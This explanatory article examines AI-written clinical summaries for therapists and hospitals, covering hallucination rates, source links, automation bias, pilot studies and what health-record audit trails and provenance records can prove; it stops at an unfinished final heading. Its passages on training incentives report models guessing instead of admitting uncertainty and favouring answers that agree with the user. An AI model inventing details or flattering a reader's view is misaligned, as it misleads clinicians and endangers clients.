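# Checking AI-written clinical summaries against their sources: what health-record audit trails teach about tools for therapists

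## What does it mean to trace a summary to its source?

Much of the work of psychotherapy happens between appointments. A therapist may assign therapeutic homework, such as keeping a journal, writing down an upsetting thought with the evidence for and against it, or rating one's mood several times a day. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 licensed therapists who assign homework and found that they used a median of five kinds. Several said the results were spread across paper notes, email attachments and whatever clients recalled aloud. When a client has written every day for three weeks and the therapist has a few minutes before the session, most of that writing will go unread.

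One remedy is to have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, condense the entries into a page. In TheraTrack, a prototype that Wang and colleagues built, every statement on that page also links to the material behind it, which makes the page a traceable summary. A source entry is the original item, such as a journal entry, mood rating, progress note or lab result, and a source link is the clickable connection to it. The therapist reads one page instead of thirty and can still look up whatever seems wrong. Being able to check doesn't guarantee that therapists will catch the model's errors, and much of the evidence on whether they do comes from hospitals, where AI summaries are already routine.

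### Summaries in hospital records

Hospitals and medical practices keep each patient's notes, results, orders and medications in an electronic health record (EHR). In February 2026 Epic, the largest vendor of these systems, said its AI chart summaries were being used over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the level of November 2025. By August more than 300 health systems were using them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic's *Real Results, Right Now* (2026) puts usage at more than 85% of the company's customers, but that figure covers all of its AI features, not just summaries. These are the seller's own counts, and they don't measure what clinicians did with the summaries they opened.

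*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chat window inside the health record at Stanford's hospitals that lets staff ask questions about a patient's whole chart. In September 2025, Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, who first had to watch a training video stressing the need to verify the output. Within three months, 1,075 users had run 23,000 sessions. Summaries were the most common task, at 30% of queries.

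Several hospital tools now link their answers to sources. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search and summary tool from Duke that cites the original data for each claim. The University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero* (2026) describes a similar assistant, still in testing in January 2026, that also searches images and scanned documents. At Stanford, users who knew consumer chatbots expected ChatEHR to provide citations too.

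### How a model writes a summary, and how it goes wrong

The software first assembles a prompt, the text the model will work from. It contains an instruction ("summarise this client's week under these headings"), the entries, and perhaps the therapist's preferences. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the software has to select what to include. ChatEHR lets the user choose a time range and types of data, and splits the record into chunks if it is still too long.

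The model then writes the summary one word or word fragment at a time. It uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The entries influence those probabilities, usually strongly enough to make the sentence accurate. But nothing in this process compares a finished sentence with the entry it came from. Some tools add a separate step to make that comparison.

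Suppose a client writes that she nearly cancelled dinner with her brother but went in the end. A summary might record this as "Client cancelled dinner with her brother." That is false, but the sentence is grammatical, sounds like a clinical note, and fits a client who has been withdrawing from people. The model has learned how such notes usually read, so it can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

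Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. The authors compare writing with a simpler task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly. Leaving out some correction terms, the relation is:

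error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

Models can't reliably sort true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, so they also make errors when they write about such facts. In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge it largely by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. When the authors asked one model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

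Summarising differs from recalling a birthday because the facts are in the model's prompt. That helps, but it does not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues also asked a model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", a question that contains its own answer, and in ten trials it wrongly answered "2" or "3" every time. The models date from the spring of 2025 and counting letters is a known weakness, so the example shows that such errors can happen but not how often. The argument about scoring suggests that where a journal is vague about when something happened or who was there, a model that has learned to guess may fill in the detail in its summary.

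*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites two other explanations alongside the statistical one: a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input, and the finding that people who rate answers during training prefer ones that agree with them. Under the proof, a tool could still get nearly every journal right. The preference for agreement seems more relevant to therapy, because the prompt may include the therapist's goals for the client and so give the model a view to agree with.

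Shah and colleagues estimated how often a working tool errs by checking the claims in 719 summaries, which clinicians had requested between September and December 2025, against the patients' records. On average, a summary contained 2.33 unsupported statements, though half of the summaries had one or none. They divide these statements into hallucinations (0.73 per summary), which have no basis in the record, and inaccuracies (1.60), which the record contradicts. Manual review of an earlier sample found mostly events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, and misunderstandings of the overall plan of care, such as mistaking a lung work-up for a heart work-up.

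The sentence about the dinner is an inaccuracy, so a link can take the reader to the entry that exposes it. A hallucination has no such entry, and a reader can discover it only by noticing that the link is missing or leads to something irrelevant.

Newer models may do better than those of late 2025, and Stanford's rate does not apply to Epic's summaries, which come from a different system. But at 16 million uses a month, even a tenth of Stanford's rate would mean three to four million unsupported statements each month.

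### Audit trail, provenance, verification, link

Software companies and hospitals describe their systems as "auditable" or "traceable", and the words can refer to quite different things.

An audit trail, or audit log, is the automatic record of who viewed, created or changed what, and when. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of the international standard for clinical trials, calls for a log that is secure, computer-generated and time-stamped, with the reason for a change where that applies. In the example, the log would show that the client's account created an entry on Tuesday night and that the therapist's account opened the summary on Friday, but not whether the summary described the dinner correctly.

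Provenance concerns where a piece of information came from, including who recorded it, when and how, and what has happened to it since. HL7's *Resource Provenance*, part of a widely used standard for exchanging health data, covers the people, devices and earlier documents that went into producing an item. The standard has a separate record for audit events, which overlaps with provenance but broadly deals with how an item is used rather than how it was produced. A provenance record for the summary could name the model as the device that produced it and Tuesday's entry as one of its sources. Both details would be correct even though the summary contains a false sentence, because that sentence did come from Tuesday's entry. HL7 also allows a provenance record to cite sources that nobody can open from it, if it identifies them unambiguously.

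In a clinical trial, human monitors do source data verification by comparing reported data with the original records, often on a sample. Under the European Medicines Agency guideline, these monitors should have no part in the clinical conduct of the trial at that site, and they should report what they find. The guideline counts data that participants enter themselves as source records, so a client's mood ratings would qualify in a trial. A monitor who compared the sentence about the dinner with Tuesday's entry would see the contradiction and write it down.

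A source link takes the reader directly to the entry, which can save a search through three weeks of journal pages. It does not provide a monitor, a sampling plan or a requirement that anyone check the entry. A therapist who follows the link is doing a small piece of source data verification, alone and on a summary they are about to use.

Clinical audit is a different activity. HQIP, the body that oversees national audits in England and Wales, defines it in its guide *What is clinical audit?* (2026) as measuring care against agreed standards and acting to improve it.

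### When a link catches an error

A link makes checking possible. For the therapist to catch the error about the dinner, the link has to lead to Tuesday's entry, the therapist has to open it, and the therapist has to notice that the entry and the sentence disagree. The chance of a catch is therefore a product:

P(catch) = P(right entry) × P(opened, if right) × P(noticed, if opened)

In an invented example, nine in ten links lead to the right entry and readers open one link in five. When they open the right entry, they notice four out of five mismatches. These readers would catch about 14% of the errors. Perfect links would raise that to 16%. If readers instead opened half of the original links, they would catch 36%.

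The middle term is the rate at which people open the links under *wrong* statements. That rate could be higher than average, since a therapist who knows the client may stop at a sentence that sounds unlike her. It could also be lower, because a model's errors tend to be plausible. An event in the wrong order or a remark credited to the wrong relative does not look odd on the page.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for its mistakes, has the same effect. William Small, a physician at the New York hospital system NYU Langone who led a study of the problem, warned in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct. After the study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note. These links help clinicians who already doubt a summary, but the safeguard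 is meant for those who believe it, and they have little reason to click.

This also makes a lack of complaints hard to interpret. Epocrates describes a ten-week hospital pilot of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts a summary overnight, refines it, checks it for hallucinations and links each statement to its source note. Made-up content was rare, at 2%, and there were no reports of citation errors. The links may have been excellent, but people notice a wrong link only when they open it, so the lack of reports could also mean that physicians rarely opened the links.

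Two kinds of error remain even if every link is correct and the reader opens them all. The source entry may be wrong or incomplete, and a faithful summary will repeat the error. The model may also leave something out. In the MedAgentBrief pilot, the missing items included events after the overnight draft, lab and pathology data stored outside the notes, and details the model had not treated as important. Omitted information has no link to check, so a therapist would find it only by reading the entries or hearing about it from the client.

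## What has been tested with therapists?

Wang and colleagues designed TheraTrack with practising therapists and then gave it to 14 therapists to try. They write in the abstract that it "enabled verification" by letting therapists go directly from a summary to the original entries. The design supports this claim if it means that therapists could look up a source, but the study offers much less evidence on whether they found errors that way.

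### From a survey to a working tool

Of the 41 survey respondents, 27 gave usable answers and assign homework. All 27 assign journals and rely on what clients tell them in the session. Fourteen also use paper worksheets, and only five use an app or website. If a worksheet never arrives, the therapist can't tell whether the client forgot it or avoided it because it was upsetting. One therapist described a "time warp" in which a goal can stall for months without anyone noticing.

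The survey also asked therapists which features they would want if they had a magic wand. Ten chose a way to follow changes in the client's condition, ten chose suggestions for the next homework task, and seven chose summaries of progress. The options included access to completed exercises but no way to check a summary against them, so the survey didn't measure how many therapists wanted source links.

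Three licensed therapists also met the researchers for an hour each week. They brought paper thought records and app screenshots, showed how they review such material, and sketched the screens they would like. Wang and colleagues used the survey and these meetings to set three aims: to collect everything in one place, to make progress visible at a glance, and to help therapists interpret the material while still being able to get to the raw entries.

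To set up TheraTrack, a therapist fills in a questionnaire about their approach and then chooses dashboard components. The software merges the client's journals, worksheets, mood ratings and any fitness tracker data into one structured file, which also supplies the data for the charts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes the summary under fixed headings such as homework completion, journals and thought records, and risk alerts.

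The therapist can also ask a chat assistant questions, such as whether a concern has come up before. The software classifies the question, retrieves the relevant data and adds them to the prompt. The therapist can choose to have the answer begin with a block headed "Relevant Raw Data", followed by the model's explanation.

Wang and colleagues write that chat answers carry source links, as the summaries do, but they don't explain how the software creates them. In their published example prompts, they ask the model for plain text and tell it not to invent anything. They also ask for "evidence-linked" phrasing in general, and for risk alerts that state what happened, when, and in which source. They don't ask for an identifier connecting a sentence to a particular entry. Another program may add the links afterwards, but it would have to match each sentence to an entry and could pick the wrong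 one.

The raw data in the chat warrant similar caution, because the example prompt suggests that the model writes that block too. The prompt tells it to present the relevant data points without interpreting them. If the model miscopied an entry, or left out one that contradicts its explanation, the therapist would still see evidence that agrees with the explanation.

### Fourteen therapists and a simulated client

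The pilot ran from March to May 2025. Each therapist attended one session, which began with a tutorial of three to five minutes. They then explored the dashboard for 15 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, and completed an interview and questionnaire that took about 45 minutes. The therapists had between one and 26 years of experience. Five had heard of AI tools but never used them, and only one had used AI in clinical work.

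They all looked at the same invented client, Elias, a first-year PhD student who fears his advisor's judgement. In his thought records he writes down an event, the thought it set off, and a more balanced response. For instance, when his girlfriend didn't answer the phone, he thought she was ignoring him on purpose, then reasoned that she was probably busy with work. A summary could say "Elias's girlfriend ignores his calls", which would stay close to his words but present a thought he had rejected as a fact.

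Eleven of the 14 therapists strongly agreed that the summaries reduced their workload, nine strongly agreed that they would recommend the dashboard, and seven were keen to use it long-term. These are good ratings for a prototype, but none of the therapists reviewed Elias's homework without the dashboard for comparison or used it to prepare for a session with one of their own clients. The workload ratings are therefore best read as expectations after a short trial.

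Eight therapists reported strong trust in the AI's output and the others reported moderate trust. They rated a single statement on a five-point scale, "I trust the AI summary and assistant", so each answer covers both the summary and the chat. In the interviews, therapists said the tool seemed low-risk because it only summarised homework and left the decisions to them. Wang and colleagues conclude that therapists often trusted their own oversight more than the model. That is a sensible basis for trust if therapists catch the model's errors when they read its output.

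### Two routes to trust

Some of the therapists came to trust TheraTrack by checking it. One, with two years of practice, worried about the connections the AI might draw and liked being able to ask, "What information did you use to make that assumption or connection?" Another compared the summary with what the client had written to see which patterns matched. When the two differed, she did not assume the summary was wrong. Therapists like her had a little more work to do because they had to reconcile the summary with their own reading.

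Others trusted TheraTrack from the start. A therapist with 18 years of practice, whose first impression had been very good, said, "I did not have a reaction to not trusting the summary." TheraTrack linked its statements to the client's raw data, which confirmed these participants' trust. According to Wang and colleagues, the links made it hard for them to imagine that TheraTrack could hallucinate.

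This inference is the riskiest finding in the study, because the false sentence about the cancelled dinner could also carry a genuine link. If therapists treat a link as proof without opening it, links could make errors harder to catch.

It also matters what the sceptical therapists checked the summary against. The charts show mood ratings and time spent on homework from the client's file, so they are a fairly independent check on statements such as "mood improved this week", but they can't show what a journal entry meant. A therapist who asks the chat assistant where a claim came from gets an answer from the same model that wrote the claim. One therapist said she did not trust the AI blindly because she looked at the detailed logs of thought records, but a bracketed note places those logs "in AI summaries", so she may have mistaken more of the model's text for the source.

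Therapists with more than three years of practice mainly valued the time TheraTrack could save, while newer ones liked having a second opinion. One therapist in her first year worried that beginners would defer to a tidy summary, as a student she knew deferred to textbooks. The worry is reasonable, though in the examples above the newer therapist asked questions and the veteran trusted at first sight. The study had 14 participants, too few to support firm conclusions about either pattern.

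Another first-year therapist said she would want the full, detailed summary at first and a "highlights" version once she had used the tool for a while. If many therapists feel that way, they will check less as they get used to the tool, and a pilot with new users will overstate how much therapists check. Wang and colleagues list usage duration among the factors that affected how much therapists depended on the tool. But everyone used it only once, for 20 minutes at most, so that finding is based on how therapists expected to behave.

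### Trusting a summary and catching its errors

Suppose a summary of Elias's month contains 20 statements, two of them false. One therapist accepts all 20 because nothing looks wrong. Another finds both errors and decides she can use the tool safely. Both might tick "strongly agree" when asked whether they trust the tool.

Researchers can tell these therapists apart only if they know which statements are false. They usually plant errors in a summary and count how many each therapist flags. They also need to count the true statements each therapist flags by mistake, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error but gain nothing from the summary.

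Wang and colleagues don't report seeding any errors in the pilot, how many links therapists opened, what share of errors therapists caught, or how accurate the summaries of Elias were. Therapists who couldn't imagine the tool making things up may have been reading accurate summaries or missing false statements. All three probabilities in the formula for catching an error remain unknown.

The setting could have increased or decreased how much the therapists checked. They had just had a tutorial on the features, and the researchers had asked them to go through every section and comment aloud, so they probably inspected the tool more closely than they would before an ordinary appointment. But Elias was fictional, so a mistake about him would harm no one. The therapists had also never met him and could not notice when a statement sounded unlike him.

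Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their discussion, writing that links do not guarantee correctness and may simply help people detect errors when they choose to check and have the time. They also note that Elias's file was well filled, whereas real clients leave sparse and contradictory entries. They recommend that future tools show how much evidence supports a broad claim and flag missing or conflicting data. The discussion is more cautious than the abstract and is the better guide to what the pilot found.

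### Narrative summaries compared with separate tabs

The test of MIND, a dashboard for mental health clinicians, included a comparison condition, which the TheraTrack pilot lacked. MIND combines clinicians' notes, session transcripts, questionnaire scores, and phone and wearable data such as sleep and steps. It shows short statements on cards, and a button on each card opens the charts and highlighted passages behind the statement.

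Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, had 16 licensed clinicians use this dashboard and an alternative that presented the same data in four separate tabs. The clinicians had six minutes with each version, with a different simulated patient each time, and then summarized the patient's condition aloud. Both versions used the same AI-assisted analysis and showed the underlying data, so the comparison was partly about layout. The study did not compare summaries with and without links.

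The clinicians rated both versions on a scale from 1 to 7. These are five of the ten ratings:

| Rating | MIND | Separate tabs | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals hidden insights | 5.75 | 3.93 | Yes |
| Supports decisions | 5.68 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Could save time | 6.25 | 4.69 | Yes |
| Clinically relevant | 6.13 | 6.13 | No |
| Trustworthy | 5.93 | 5.87 | No |

Clinicians' scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the versions, even though they thought MIND could save them time. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians kept control of their decisions. A simpler explanation is that everyone had the same six minutes and the same task. The result is also a reason for caution about TheraTrack's workload ratings, which came from people who had nothing to compare it with.

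MIND's design shows more clearly than TheraTrack's what a link is supposed to connect. The software runs statistical tests on some of the numerical data to find changes since the last session, then puts each result into a sentence template. A language model combines several of these facts into a statement of fewer than 15 words and lists the facts it used. Further steps reword the statement for clinicians, and Zou and colleagues warn that the meaning can shift in the process.

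Their safeguard is the button on each card, meant to prompt clinicians to verify statements that "seemed nonsensical to them". The button will do little to catch a plausible error, such as a claim that an anxious patient slept worse after a stressful week when the sleep data show no change.

The study did not test whether clinicians would find such a statement. Zou and colleagues report no seeded errors, and they told participants that nobody would grade the quality of their reviews or the number of insights they found. Participants may also have had few errors to find, because two mental health experts had already vetted batches of the generated text until both approved it. While vetting, the experts flagged statements that the raw data did not clearly support. This is encouraging for deliberate review, but the experts were looking for such statements, so their success is a weak guide to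 what a clinician would catch in six hurried minutes before a session.

Four clinicians said that being able to open the underlying data strengthened their confidence in MIND. Zou and colleagues write that most participants actively checked the raw data, but don't report how often. They also describe two clinicians as "overtrusting" the AI. One said, "I trust AI fully," and had the highest possible score on a questionnaire about attitudes to AI. The other had one of the lowest scores in the group and more than ten years of experience, so a less favourable attitude to AI doesn't guarantee careful checking.

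### Errors that counsellors and psychiatrists did notice

No study published in 2026 appears to have measured how many planted errors therapists find in summaries. The closest is a field trial of CAIA, a set of AI tools for counselling by email. In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) had 34 professional counsellors use the tools for four weeks with trained students who played clients. Three of CAIA's functions summarise what the client has written and attach a quotation mark to relevant points. Counsellors can hover over the mark to see the source passage or click it to go to the original message.

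The software recorded how often counsellors opened each panel and for how long, with 1,128 openings in total. Steigerwald and colleagues report no figures for hovering over or clicking the source marks. That is a pity, because their study combined realistic cases, working source links and a tracking system.

The counsellors did notice errors. Some reported finding information "with no basis in the message content", and others said that summaries had missed something crucial. They were most critical of a diagram of the client's family and social circle, which drew 14 negative comments and one positive. It gave people the wrong roles and showed the same institution twice. The developers describe source passages for the three summary functions but not for the diagram, so the counsellors probably recognised these mistakes because they had read the emails. Reading them was feasible because each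 exchange averaged about five client messages, which the screen showed next to the AI panels. A therapist who needs a summary because she hasn't read three weeks of journals can't catch mistakes this way.

These comments don't show what share of the AI's errors the counsellors caught, because the researchers did not report checking all 1,257 outputs for errors. The model was also fairly small, with 24 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make fewer but subtler mistakes.

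The tracking data also show that counsellors often moved back and forth between a panel of facts about the client's situation and a panel of hypotheses about the case. Steigerwald and colleagues read this as comparing interpretation with evidence. But the AI had extracted the facts as well, so a counsellor who stayed within those two panels was testing one AI output against another, much like the therapist who asked TheraTrack's chat assistant to explain itself.

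*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026), a larger study of behaviour, analysed 27,778 messages that 108 crisis counsellors had edited while using an AI assistant in live practice. Edits are better evidence than ratings that people engage with a text. However, making a draft warmer leaves the same kind of trace as correcting a mistake. The counsellors were also editing messages to clients, not summaries of what clients had written.

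Clinicians can also be satisfied with wording that others consider potentially inaccurate. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician praised an AI note-taker for writing that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations" when the question had been whether the patient could hear voices. The clinician considered this a good translation into professional language, but the researchers saw a possible accuracy problem because the phrase may suggest a more explicit assessment than the one that took place.

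Even specialists looking for errors don't always agree on them. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists 63 clinical notes along with versions that GPT-3.5, a much older model, had rewritten for patients. The psychiatrists compared each pair closely and found behaviour attributed to the wrong family member, speculative additions and changes of clinical meaning. In one note, "No suicidality" became a statement that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts. The original term also covers intentions and behaviour, so the rewrite ruled out less than the psychiatrist had.

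The three psychiatrists scored 0.64 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, just under the usual minimum of 0.67. They had both texts in front of them and had been asked to look for differences. A therapist reading a summary before a session must first decide to open the source, and the difference may then be as small as the one between "no suicidality" and "no suicidal thoughts".

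## What does the audit trail in a health record prove?

The trials of TheraTrack, MIND and CAIA produced no counts of how often anyone opened a source link. Hospitals routinely collect this kind of data in their audit trails. An audit trail is good evidence of who did what and when. It is much weaker evidence that anyone read a note, and it does not show whether the note is true.

### One note in the log

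Suppose the therapist in the dinner example trusts the summary and writes in Friday's progress note that her client cancelled dinner with her brother. On Monday a psychiatrist at the same clinic opens the note. A few minutes later the client phones and mentions the dinner, and the therapist corrects the note. A simplified log would look like this:

| Time | User | Patient | Action | Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
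| Friday 16:05:12 | Therapist | Client 2041 | Create | Progress note, version 1 |
| Friday 16:11:40 | Therapist | Client 2041 | Sign | Progress note, version 1 |
| Monday 13:24:05 | Psychiatrist | Client 2041 | View | Progress note, version 1 |
| Monday 13:30:48 | Therapist | Client 2041 | Amend and sign | Progress note, version 2 |

The times establish the order of events, so the clocks have to agree. In the US, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for record software. Its criterion for logs, in *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024), requires software to use a clock that synchronises over the network. If the clock behind Monday's "view" ran ten minutes fast, the psychiatrist would seem to have opened the note after the correction.

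The user field identifies an account, so anyone who uses an unlocked computer is recorded under whichever account is signed in. According to the clarifications in ONC's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance*, a user can be a clinician, an office worker or a piece of software, but not a patient. The log can therefore list a program that drafts summaries as a user, but it need not list a client who types a journal entry at home. ONC expects patient portals to keep a separate history of patients' logins, views and downloads. But the main US criterion for audit logs does not cover the source entries that matter most in therapy, those written by clients, so a developer who wants a log of them has to choose to build one.

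The patient field lets a privacy officer list everyone who has opened a particular chart. If the therapist had typed her note into the wrong client's chart, this field would show the wrong client, because the software records which chart she typed in, not whom the note was about.

The last two fields record what the user did and to which item. How much they reveal depends on the software. For example, a screen that loads six notes at once may generate six "views" even if the psychiatrist looked at only one.

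The log may also not show how long the psychiatrist looked at the note. ONC takes its list of required contents from a technical standard, ASTM E2147-18. *Auditable events and tamper-resistance (MU3)*, from the developers of the open-source record system OpenEMR, identifies one section of that standard as "duration of access" and treats it as outside the scope of certification. ONC's current list omits that section. A certified system can therefore record that the psychiatrist opened the note at 13:24 without recording whether she closed it two seconds or ten minutes later.

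### Originals, amendments and signatures

When the therapist corrects her note, the software should not overwrite Friday's text. HL7, the standards body behind the provenance format, describes a method that keeps the original entry with its signature and adds a new entry with its own signature. Anyone with access can then compare the two versions and see that Monday's correction removed the mention of the cancelled dinner.

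A signature shows that a person accepted a particular text. The therapist signed version 1 as her note, although it contained a false sentence. If she had pasted that sentence in from an AI summary without checking it, the signature would look the same. The version history also doesn't show which version is right. The later version usually is, but a clinician who fears a complaint may amend an accurate note to make it more flattering. A stated reason for the change, such as "client corrected this by phone", would help a later reader judge.

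The log needs protection from the users whose actions it records. Under ONC's criterion, logging must be on by default, and if the software allows anyone to switch it off, only a limited set of users may do so. The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete what it has logged, and it must be able to detect whether someone has altered the log.

Hashing is a common way to detect alterations. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In one design, the software computes each fingerprint from the new log entry together with the fingerprint before it:

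fingerprint of entry *n* = H(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

If somebody later changes "13:24" to "13:34" in the third entry, that entry's fingerprint and every later one no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole system could recompute them all, so it helps to keep a copy somewhere else. The fingerprints give strong protection to the note's history, but they don't show whether the note is accurate, since a false sentence gets just as valid a fingerprint as a true one.

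### The rules in late 2026

The HIPAA Security Rule governs the protection of electronic health information in the US. According to the US health department's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter*, the rule's provision on audit controls, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires healthcare organisations and their contractors to have "hardware, software, and/or procedural mechanisms that record and examine activity" in systems that hold or use such information. A company that runs a summary tool for a clinic would normally be one of those contractors. The provision does not list which fields an audit trail must record.

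HIPAA requires organisations to examine activity in their systems as well as record it, so a log that nobody reviews provides only part of the safeguard. TRICARE's *Audit Controls* (2003), a briefing from the US military's health programme, distinguishes the duty to install a logging mechanism from the duty, set out elsewhere in the rule, to review what it produces.

The department proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. The EHR Association, a trade group of record vendors, says in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the revision will not arrive before July 2027. The existing text applies until then. The proposal would use the number 164.312(b) for encryption, so the citation may later refer to a different requirement.

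ONC's certification criteria are more detailed than HIPAA, but the programme is voluntary, and a stand-alone tool for therapists may never go through it. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview Presentation* (2026) proposed removing the criteria for audit logs, audit reports and amendments. The final rule of October 2026 goes less far, cutting 14 of the 60 criteria and revising seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, writes that regulators preserved the foundational privacy and security requirements, which suggests that the audit-log criterion survived. Even if it was cut, it still applies in early December 2026, because most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, and ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026)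 schedules publication for 28 October.

The same rule drops the requirement for developers of certified software to display AI "model cards" at the point of care, according to Pennic. These would have shown clinicians what data a predictive tool had learned from and how its developers had tested it. That might have helped clinicians judge how far to trust a tool in general, but it could not have shown whether a particular sentence about a patient was correct.

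Certification also depends heavily on developers reading the rules closely. Since September 2017, they have met the audit-log criterion by attesting that their software conforms, and the certifying body verifies that they have made the attestation. OpenEMR's developers marked their system "Ready to sign self-declaration" while noting that the regulation, as they read it, cited two sections that the current log standard did not contain. The regulation's citations now differ from the ones they described.

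The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025) requires record systems to log who accessed a person's data, which categories of data they saw, and when, and it gives people a right to find out who has looked at their records. These provisions are due to apply from March 2029 at the earliest, beginning with patient summaries and prescriptions. If a similar right ever covered therapy journals, a client could find out whether her therapist had opened her entries.

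### AuditEvent and Provenance

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the HL7 data standard that includes the Provenance format, calls its log entries AuditEvents. *Provenance vs Audit* (2016), a post on a blog about health data security, explains that an AuditEvent can record any event, whereas Provenance is not meant to record reading. All four lines in the example could be AuditEvents. The therapist's creation and amendment of the note would each also have a Provenance record, which can carry her signature, but the psychiatrist's view would not.

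Provenance and AuditEvent records usually come from different programs. HL7 assigns Provenance to the application that initiates a change and says that the application responding to the request often writes the AuditEvent. This difference is useful when the initiating application is an AI tool. Suppose the tool asks a server for three weeks of daily journal entries and writes a summary. The server logs 21 reads by software, even if no person has seen an entry. A clinic that counts "views" to find out whether anyone reads clients' journals must therefore first exclude views by software.

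The tool creates a Provenance record naming the entries it used. HL7 calls such a record an "assertion", and here the assertion comes from the same tool that wrote the summary. A clinic could check the record against the server's log without reading the summary. If the tool cites an entry it never retrieved, the citation is suspect. This check would miss the error about the dinner, though, because the tool did retrieve Tuesday's entry.

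A clinician who doubts a sentence would rarely open either record. HL7 states that AuditEvent content is not meant to be used directly by healthcare providers or patients, and that access would typically be limited to security, privacy and system administration. Reports drawn from it, such as a list of disclosures for a patient, can still be useful. In its current draft, HL7 adds that the records are very sensitive and that a version for patients may need masking. A source link is therefore different from a hospital's audit trail, because it is made for the reader, while most readers of the chart never see the audit trail.

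### Snooping, lawsuits and unread logs

Privacy officers use audit logs to find improper access. They can list everyone who opened a celebrity's or a colleague's chart and ask why each person needed it. Staff who expect that question have a reason not to look, so the log can deter snooping even when nobody is reading it, although the deterrent weakens once staff realise that nobody ever reads it.

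Misuse of health records can continue for a year when nobody regularly reviews the audit log. In February 2017 the US health department's civil rights office announced a $5.5 million settlement with Memorial Healthcare System in Florida. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated medical practice to get into patients' records daily from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 people. The office faulted the organisation for failing to review records of system activity regularly. Source links are similarly no help to a therapist who never opens them, and no regulator will ask whether the therapist did.

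After something goes wrong, lawyers and investigators use logs to work out what happened. ONC's clarifications require systems to capture actions in a way that supports "forensic reconstruction of the sequence of changes to a patient's chart". Suppose the psychiatrist in the example raised the client's medication at 13:28 because the client seemed to be withdrawing from her family. The log would show that the psychiatrist had opened version 1 and that the correction came about three minutes after her decision. It could not show that the sentence about the dinner influenced her, and it would not reverse the prescription.

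### What researchers learn from logs

Researchers use the same data to study clinicians' work, including how long they spend on it. *Use of electronic clinical documentation* (Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues, 2011) analysed the logs of an urban academic medical centre to see who wrote notes and who opened them. It found that 16% of the notes were never read by anyone. The share that no other user read was 38% for nurses' notes, 16% for senior physicians' notes and 8% for notes by doctors in training. Views also fell quickly as notes aged.

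A note counts as "read" here if the log contains a view of it. The true share of unread notes is probably higher than 16%, since some people will have opened a note and closed it again or looked only at the last line. A few notes may have reached readers in other ways, such as a colleague copying the text into a later note. Still, a log is generally fairly convincing evidence that someone did not read something, and much weaker evidence that they did.

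The study comes from one centre and is 15 years old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current practice. But it shows that professionals with a duty to a patient can leave a substantial part of the record unopened, even when opening it takes one click.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to track how 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used AI-drafted replies from October 2023 to August 2024. The AI drafted a reply to every patient message, and the professionals could use the draft or write their own. Overall use was 19.4%. It rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model, most clearly among physicians.

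The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so the 19.4% is probably a share of only the messages that got a reply. If it were a share of all drafts, nearly every reply would have started from one, and use would hardly count as low. Out of every 100 messages, then, about 20 probably got a reply, and about four of those replies used the draft. Staff had to look through or ignore the other 96 drafts.

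The low figure doesn't show that professionals checked the drafts carefully, because the logs don't record why they left four out of five unused. A professional may have ignored a draft because it was wrong, because it was too long, or because typing "yes, that's fine" was quicker. The study's analysis of the texts suggests that style was at least part of the reason, since physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Using a draft also doesn't show that anyone compared it with the chart.

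The study also found that drafts cut the time to answer a message by 6.76% but slightly increased the number of steps. Logs are well suited to measuring speed and use. To check whether the replies were correct, researchers would have had to compare them with the patients' records.

### A log of opened links

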